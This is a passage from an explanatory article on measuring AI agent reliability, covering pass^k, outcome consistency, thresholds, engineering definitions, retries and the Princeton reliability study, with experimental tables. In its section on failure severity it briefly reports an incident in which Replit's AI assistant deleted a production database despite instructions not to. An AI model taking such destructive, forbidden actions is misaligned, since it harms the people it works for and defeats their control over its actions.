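| OpenCUA | Ordinary sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | |
| | Deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% | +20* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | +23* |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Ordinary sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | |
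| | Deterministic | 29.0% | 20.5% | +19* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | +14* |

(The last row contains an error somewhere. A rise from 15.2% to 16.9% of 361 tasks is six tasks, not 14.)

Deterministic decoding made two models more reliable and Qwen less so, though a gap remained in all three. A deterministic model should act identically whenever it sees identical screens, so the remaining differences between runs probably come from the desktop, perhaps from a page that loads slightly later. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to such small changes. That would fit Qwen's result, but not those of the other two models.

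### Changing one suspected cause at a time

The same team tested other possible causes on stronger models. Each cell below gives pass^1, pass^3, and the net change in the number of tasks completed all three times. The first four changes are compared with the original setting. The two rows with plans are compared with the clarified instructions, which those runs also used.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
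|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 / 45.4 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 50.8 / 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes | 56.1 / 41.6 (−10) | 67.5 / 55.7 (−20*) | 51.6 / 35.5 (−1) |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1 / 57.6 (+48*) | 73.1 / 67.3 (+22*) | 55.5 / 38.2 (+9) |
| Retries without feedback | 64.5 / 55.7 (+41*) | 73.2 / 66.8 (+20*) | 62.3 / 49.6 (+50*) |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0 / 63.2 (+68*) | 77.4 / 70.6 (+34*) | 72.7 / 63.4 (+100*) |
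| Plan from earlier runs | 71.0 / 61.8 (+15) | 71.3 / 63.2 (−15*) | 56.7 / 43.5 (+19*) |
| Refined plan | 72.5 / 65.1 (+27*) | 73.0 / 66.2 (−4) | 56.3 / 42.4 (+15) |

(For GPT-5, the net changes from the original setting are about four tasks higher than the pass^3 figures imply, which is too little to affect the conclusions.)

**Cosmetic changes.** One of the three runs used the original desktop, and the other two used the altered desktops described earlier, which differed only in appearance and time zone. Claude lost a net 20 tasks. Its average success rate also fell. If the run on the original desktop was typical, the rate on the altered desktops was about 66%, four points lower than before. Some of the loss therefore came from a lower chance of success on the altered desktops, rather than from more variation between runs of the same task. The team altered several properties at once, so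 the experiment doesn't show which caused the loss.

**Clarified instructions.** More explicit instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude considerably. For Kimi, the gain in tasks completed three times was not significant, but the gain in successes per task was significant in a paired test. The size of these gains depends on how the clarifications were written. A language model that could see the grader's code wrote them, adding whatever the grader checked and the instruction left out. The researchers then corrected 25 of the 361 by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it too easy. They looked for such cases among tasks where the success rates of GPT-5 or Claude had shifted sharply, so the corrections may slightly favour those two models.

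Some of the clarifications compensated for a faulty grader. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen, but the grader accepted only a document with exactly three entries. Agents that followed the original instruction failed every time. When the clarified version asked for three addresses, the success rate rose to 100%. That improvement reflects neither a more reliable agent nor a less ambiguous instruction. Some of the gain from clarification would carry over to ordinary work, because real users can say which outcome they want, but they couldn't make corrections like this one without the grader's code.

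**Retries and feedback.** In the two retry settings, the grader checked the result after each attempt, and an agent that had failed could try again up to five times, so a single "run" could contain up to six attempts. Pass^3 in these settings is the chance that three such runs all end in success. An agent with retries is a different system from one that gets a single attempt, and it needs a dependable automatic check when in use.

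When GPT-5 retried without feedback, its success rate rose only from 57.6% to 64.5%. Under the Beta distribution that matched this agent's results earlier, the chance of at least one success in six fresh runs would be about 75%. Retries probably helped less than fresh runs would have because the agent continued on the desktop it had already altered, with its first interpretation still in the conversation.

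Feedback made retries much more useful, most of all for Kimi, which gained 100 tasks. The feedback came from a simulated user who knew what the grader checked. In one task, Claude was told to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". It turned off the setting of that name, but the grader was checking a different one, the delay before the screen counts as inactive. The simulated user named the exact setting and the value it should have, and Claude then passed. Few real users could have told it that. Even so, both retry settings allowed the same number of attempts, so the extra gain with feedback came from the information it provided.

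**Plans from earlier runs.** A language model wrote these plans from each agent's previous runs. They helped GPT-5 in both rounds and Kimi mostly in the first, but Claude initially did worse with them. To write the plans, the model used the grader's results showing which runs had succeeded, so the method suits a recurring job whose first few results someone checks, but not a new job.

The plans seem to have contributed to Claude's loss by keeping it from improving on some tasks. The agents received a plan only for tasks on which at least one run had failed. Claude therefore had no plan for the tasks it completed three times before but not afterwards, and those losses were due to chance. By chance alone, about as many of its other tasks should have moved up to three successes, but fewer did. The researchers suspect that this is because Claude often works by writing code, and the screenshots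 given to the model that wrote the plans did not show the code's effects.

None of these changes closed the gap. The highest scores came from Claude in the setting with retries and feedback, where it succeeded on 77.4% of runs and completed 70.6% of tasks all three times.

### What training changed

Developers can also train a model on the kind of work it will do. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on 187 business tasks, none of which were among the 507 in the test. The reward was each run's pass-or-fail grade. The model's success rate on the test rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's.

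Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. The chance of at least one success in five runs did not change significantly, and with 20 runs the two versions were almost indistinguishable on this measure. The estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training. Training thus seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, without enabling it to do many new ones. They draw the same conclusion.

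This result is unsurprising given the training method, which has the model attempt a task eight times and strengthens whatever the successful attempts did differently from the failed ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the researchers replaced such groups with others. They had also left out tasks on which the original model seemed to have less than an 8% or more than a 90% chance of success. The model therefore learned almost entirely from tasks with mixed results. To teach a model tasks it has never completed, a developer would need another source of successful examples, such as a stronger model or a person.

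After training, the success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of the smaller changes must be due to chance, since each version of the model had only 20 runs per task. But 164 of the differences were individually significant at the 5% level, compared with about 25 expected if training had no effect. The original model had never succeeded on 54 tasks, and 19 of those had at least one success after training. The overall chance of at least one success in 20 runs stayed level, so about as many tasks must have gone from occasional success to none.

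This was one training run on one model, and the original model already succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement on that measure. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts is a reasonable way to narrow the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. Developers would still have to test repeated success on each task, because the average can rise even when the agent starts failing some tasks it used to complete every time.

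## Other definitions of reliability and what this one leaves out

Repeated-run reliability, R_k, is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Other researchers use "reliability" to mean other things, such as getting the same result every time, succeeding in most runs, or working without failure for a set period. Four imaginary agents, whose runs are independent, illustrate the differences. One always fails, one always succeeds, one succeeds half the time on every task, and one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

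| Measure | Formula | Always fails | Always succeeds | p = 0.5 on every task | Perfect on half the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | average of p^5 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Outcome consistency | average of (2p − 1)^2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliability among tasks solved at least once | pass^5 / pass@5 | undefined | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| At least 4 of 5 runs succeed | average of p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
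| Share of tasks with p of 0.9 or more | G(0.9) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No failure in five randomly chosen tasks | (pass^1)^5 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| pass@5 | average of 1 − (1 − p)^5 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 |

### Consistency apart from capability

The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes outcome consistency to measure reliability separately from capability. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail grade is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, which equals (2p − 1)^2. An agent that always fails a task therefore gets the maximum score of 1.

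They give two main reasons for this choice. First, an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, as in the earlier comparison of agents A and B. Second, an inconsistent agent can give different answers to customers with the same case, which could lead to complaints and legal claims. Their example is an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two.

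Pass^5 already covers the first reason, since it separates the last two agents in the table, at 0.5 and 0.03. The second reason requires a new measure, because equal treatment matters even when the agent's usual answer is wrong. But an agent that wrongly denies every refund is still useless to someone who wants refunds handled correctly.

Their position does point to a real weakness of R_k, which mixes capability with consistency. A pass^k of 0.3 could belong to an agent that can do only 30% of the tasks or to one that can do all of them unpredictably. The best reply is to publish pass^1 as well. If C is the average outcome consistency, then

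pass^2 = pass^1 − (1 − C)/4

so anyone who knows pass^1 and pass^2 can calculate C.

Outcome consistency (C) isn't fully separate from capability either. By Jensen's inequality, an agent with an average success rate of m has a C of at least (2m − 1)^2. C is therefore at least 0.81 when average success is 95% or 5%, but can be 0 when it is 50%, so very weak agents get high consistency scores too.

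Estimates of C from a few runs are too high. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of K runs, the expected value of (2p̂ − 1)^2 is the true value plus four times the variance of p̂:

(2p − 1)^2 + 4p(1 − p)/K

Rabanser and colleagues used K = 5 runs. With p = 0.5, the true value is 0, but the expected estimate is 4 × 0.25/5 = 0.2. Listing the outcomes confirms this. All five runs agree 6.25% of the time, for a score of 1. They split four to one 31.25% of the time, for a score of 0.36, and three to two 62.5% of the time, for 0.04. The weighted average of these scores is 0.2.

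In general the bias is (1 − C)/K. It preserves the expected order of agents tested with the same K, but it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth when K is 5. Multiplying the estimate by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1 removes the bias, so an estimate of 0.6 from five runs becomes 0.5.

The bias is larger with two runs per task. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Outcome consistency would be 0.83 without the correction and 0.65 with it.

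Princeton's *Methodology* page gives a different formula, which divides each task's variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of 0.25. With five runs, any task with mixed results then scores zero, so an agent that succeeds on a task four times in five gets 0 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25 in the published paper, and they thank readers for finding a mistake in the calculation in an earlier preprint.

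### Four dimensions and fifteen models

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues group the metrics under four dimensions that they found repeatedly in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs repeat | Average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency |
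| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − grade)^2 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

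They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in different orders.

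Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The formula may also explain part of the result, since a small model that fails a hard task five times out of five gets the maximum consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

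Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool failures and changes in data format, but many were sensitive to rephrased instructions. I would be careful with the result on tool failures.

The printed code for injecting faults selects one tool call in five, then retries that call up to three times before passing any error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail 10.5% of the time. If the experiment ran this code, the agents saw an error on only about 2% of calls.

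Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its owner can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

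R_k leaves out predictability. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of runs but flags four fifths of those failures to a person, who fixes them. Its chance of 20 successes in a row is 12%, but the chance that none of the 20 runs fails unnoticed is 67%. The second figure is more useful to an owner who has staff available to fix flagged failures.

Rabanser and colleagues reply to two objections in an appendix. The first is that reliability doesn't need separate measurement, because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. They answer that users can reweight or drop dimensions to suit their purpose.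 This is reasonable, but it also means the equally weighted overall score suits few purposes exactly.

The study's main finding is plausible but rests on two benchmarks, each run with one harness. Rabanser and colleagues also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Reliability among tasks solved at least once

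Another way to separate consistency from capability is to leave out the tasks an agent never solves. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, define stability as pass^4 divided by pass@4, the probability that all four runs succeed given that at least one does. They trained small models to answer questions by writing logical formulas and checking them with a solver program, and tested the models on 7,254 problems.

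| Model | pass^1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 0.661 |
| 4B, after training | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 0.919 |
| 9B, before training | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% | 0.863 |
| 9B, after training | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% | 0.936 |

Here stability adds little to pass^4, because pass@4 is close to 100% in every row. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the high pass@4 partly to questions with only a few fixed options. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives at least one right answer in four attempts 94% of the time.

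The ratio is more informative when pass@k is low. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3, which is a stability between 0.33 and 0.5.

However, stability can fall when an agent improves. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a stability of 1. If it learns to solve each of the other tasks 20% of the time, pass^4 stays at about 0.50 but pass@4 rises to 0.80, so stability drops to 0.63. To compare two versions of an agent fairly, an evaluator should choose the tasks in advance and use the same ones for both.

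### Thresholds

Requiring every run to succeed is too strict if a few failures are acceptable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, therefore ask how likely it is that at least a share τ of k runs succeed. If m is τ × k, rounded up, their estimate for a task with c successes in n runs is

Σ C(c,j) × C(n−c, k−j) / C(n,k), for j from m to k

Each term is the share of groups of k runs that contain exactly j successes. When τ is 1, only the term for j = k remains and the formula becomes the unbiased estimate of pass^k. When τ is close to 0, one success is enough and it becomes pass@k. Liu and colleagues call the measure G-Pass@k with a threshold. (They use plain G-Pass@k for the version without a threshold, which is identical to pass^k, and the scorio library lists it as another name for pass^k.)

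The threshold can change which model scores higher. In one set of tests on competition mathematics, with 16 answers per problem, Qwen2.5-72B scored 47.3% and Mistral-Large 39.4% when half the answers had to be right. When all 16 had to be right, Mistral-Large scored 32.9% and Qwen2.5-72B 29.0%. These models are old, but the example shows why a report should state the threshold.

A threshold also changes the measure's limit as k grows. An agent with p = 0.8 gets at least 12 of 16 runs right 80% of the time and all 16 right 2.8% of the time. If τ stays at 0.75 as the number of runs increases, the first probability approaches 1, because the observed success rate settles near 0.8. On a task with p = 0.7, it would approach 0. The measure therefore approaches the share of tasks with a success probability above τ.

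That share, the G(τ) of the earlier comparison, is useful because a manager can use it to see how many of the jobs the agent can do at the required standard. But it is difficult to measure. If every task has p = 0.8 and an evaluator runs each ten times, 38% of the tasks will show at least nine successes and appear to meet a standard of 0.9.

The evaluator should instead count only tasks whose lower bound on p meets the standard. *CORE-RL* separates the choice of standard from the choice of confidence level. The standard reflects how much risk the owner will accept, and the confidence level reflects how sure the evaluator wants to be that the agent meets it. A high standard requires many runs. For a standard of 0.99, each task needs its own 299 clean runs.

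Systems that answer questions can also combine several runs into one answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines the reliability level as the highest confidence level at which users can trust the system's most frequent answer. If a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time. But taking the most common result doesn't work for actions such as issuing a refund, because each run would issue another one.

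### The engineering definition

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a specified time under specified conditions. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and each fails independently with probability f. The probability of no failure in t days is then

R(t) = e^(−r × f × t)

If an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day for a shop and fails on one in 10,000, it has a 90% chance of getting through a day without a failure and a 5% chance of getting through a 30-day month. As with any series of varied requests, these chances depend only on the agent's average success rate, so this definition can't distinguish the last two agents in the opening table.

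Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. It requires a clear meaning of failure, but an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. It also requires an operational profile, the distribution of requests the system will receive, but agents encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Finally, it requires stable operating conditions, but the software, data and users around an agent keep changing.

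These objections are strong for a general assistant that browses the web, but weaker for a refund agent in one shop, whose owner can define a correct refund, look up past requests and control which tools the agent has. Besides, pass^k and outcome consistency also depend on a definition of success, a set of tasks and an environment. A benchmark fixes all three, but the same objections apply when someone uses its score elsewhere.

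If the operational profile is uncertain, an evaluator can use a range of profiles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides requests into kinds and estimates a failure probability for each. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of refunds and 10% of exchanges, and the shop expects exchanges to make up between 10% and 30% of requests. The overall failure rate is then between 1.9% and 3.7%, and the chance of handling 50 requests without a failure is between 15% and 38%.

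*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the engineering definition to banks, defining reliability as "performance and containment under stated conditions over a stated interval". A bank would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls limit it. An agent that prepares a loan application but waits for approval before every change needs different tests from one that declines card payments within milliseconds. The paper is a working draft, not an established standard, but its definition makes the conditions explicit, which a pass^k figure alone does not.

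### Is the choice of k arbitrary?

τ-bench reports results up to k = 8, Thinkingbox uses 20 and *SWE Atlas* uses 3. Since rankings can reverse as k changes, an evaluator could choose the value that favours a particular agent. Often the number of runs someone could afford determines k, which says nothing about how customers will use the agent.

One way to avoid choosing is to add up R_k over every k from 1 upwards. For independent runs, this gives the average number of successes before the first failure:

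p + p^2 + p^3 + … = p/(1 − p)

The sum is 99 for p = 0.99 but infinite for p = 1, so a single task that the agent always completes would make a benchmark's average infinite.

The agent's job should determine k, so the choice is arbitrary only when the job is unspecified. A weekly report that has to be right all year needs k = 52, and a monthly one needs k = 12. Because a benchmark isn't tied to a single job, its developers should publish the whole curve and let readers pick the value that matches their use.

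### How bad a failure is

R_k counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes misnames a folder, and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. Both have an R_8 of 17%. Real agents have also made destructive mistakes. The study cites an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and some failures in *CoworkerBench* could not be undone.

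The Princeton safety score weights violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks and one that does serious harm on 1% therefore both score 0.99. Few owners would consider them equally safe, so the weights need to reflect how much harm each kind of violation actually does.

A better reply is to apply the all-runs definition a second time, with a grader that fails a run only if the agent did something destructive. If that happens in 1% of runs, the chance of 100 runs without it is 37%. Requiring every run to succeed may be excessive when failures involve folder names, but it is appropriate when they involve deleted documents. In a similar scheme by Hsu and colleagues, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement cannot get a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

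### Rephrased requests and changing systems

Repeating an identical task doesn't show how an agent performs when a customer words the request differently or a tool stops responding. *ReliabilityBench* extends pass^k to a function R(k, ε, λ), where ε is the amount of change to the instruction and λ is the intensity of injected faults. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell 8.8 points, from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with reworded ones that included distractions and corrections. The study was small, with 20 tasks and two runs per setting, and the models it tested are now old.

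*AI Agent Systems* (2026) suggests reporting two figures across altered conditions: the average success rate and the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds under every condition. The second figure can mislead when each condition is run only once. An agent with p = 0.9 under each of five conditions would score 0.59, although the conditions don't affect it. An evaluator needs several runs per condition to distinguish sensitivity to the conditions from ordinary variation between runs.

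The capped ratio in the Princeton study has a related problem. An agent unaffected by rephrasing will, by chance, do slightly better in some tests and slightly worse in others. Because the ratio is capped at 1, the better results can't offset the worse ones, and the agent's average score falls below 1.

The all-runs definition can cover rephrasing if the wording varies between runs, as the customer's replies do in Thinkingbox. Future changes are harder to cover, because a test run today can't include a model released next month. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give each certificate of reliability a scope, and the certificate doesn't carry over to a different mix of tasks, a new model version or a rearranged system. Hsu and colleagues add an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel the reliability claim, such as new tools or wider access rights.

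### When retries are allowed

Requiring every attempt to succeed is the wrong test when someone can check each result and try again. Brooker makes an exception for cases where results can be checked dependably, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can choose the best of several outputs. Many jobs still need both pass@k and a measure of success on every attempt.

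Suppose an agent with p = 0.7 may make up to three independent attempts at each job, and a perfect checker rejects the failures. Its chance of completing a single job, pass@3, is 0.973. Under the all-runs definition, its chance of completing 20 jobs in a row is 0.973^20, or 58%, compared with under 0.1% without retries.

The result depends on the checker. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, the chance of completing a job correctly falls to 95.6% and the chance of completing 20 in a row falls to 41%. Retries also have to be harmless and take an acceptable amount of time and computing power. Milletarì and Kundu warn that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, which use a lot of both.

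### Matching the definition to the decision

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Can one recurring job run unattended? | R_k, with k equal to the number of repeats in the period |
| How many jobs can the agent take over? | Share of tasks whose lower bound on p meets the standard |
| Will a month of varied requests go well? | Engineering definition, with a realistic mix of requests |
| Will identical cases get identical answers? | Outcome consistency, reported with average success |
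| Has training made an agent steadier on tasks it could already do? | pass^k on a fixed list of those tasks |
| Is a batch good enough if staff can fix a few errors? | At least m of k runs succeed |
| Can a dependable checker reject bad results? | pass@k, with the cost of retries |
| Could a failure do lasting damage? | Probability of no severe failure in k runs |

How reliable an agent must be depends on who sees the result before it takes effect. Princeton's *Key Findings* page suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent that manages a database alone. One agent may also need several measures of reliability. A shop could accept a few late refunds a month but refuse to use an agent with more than a tiny chance of sending money to the wrong person.
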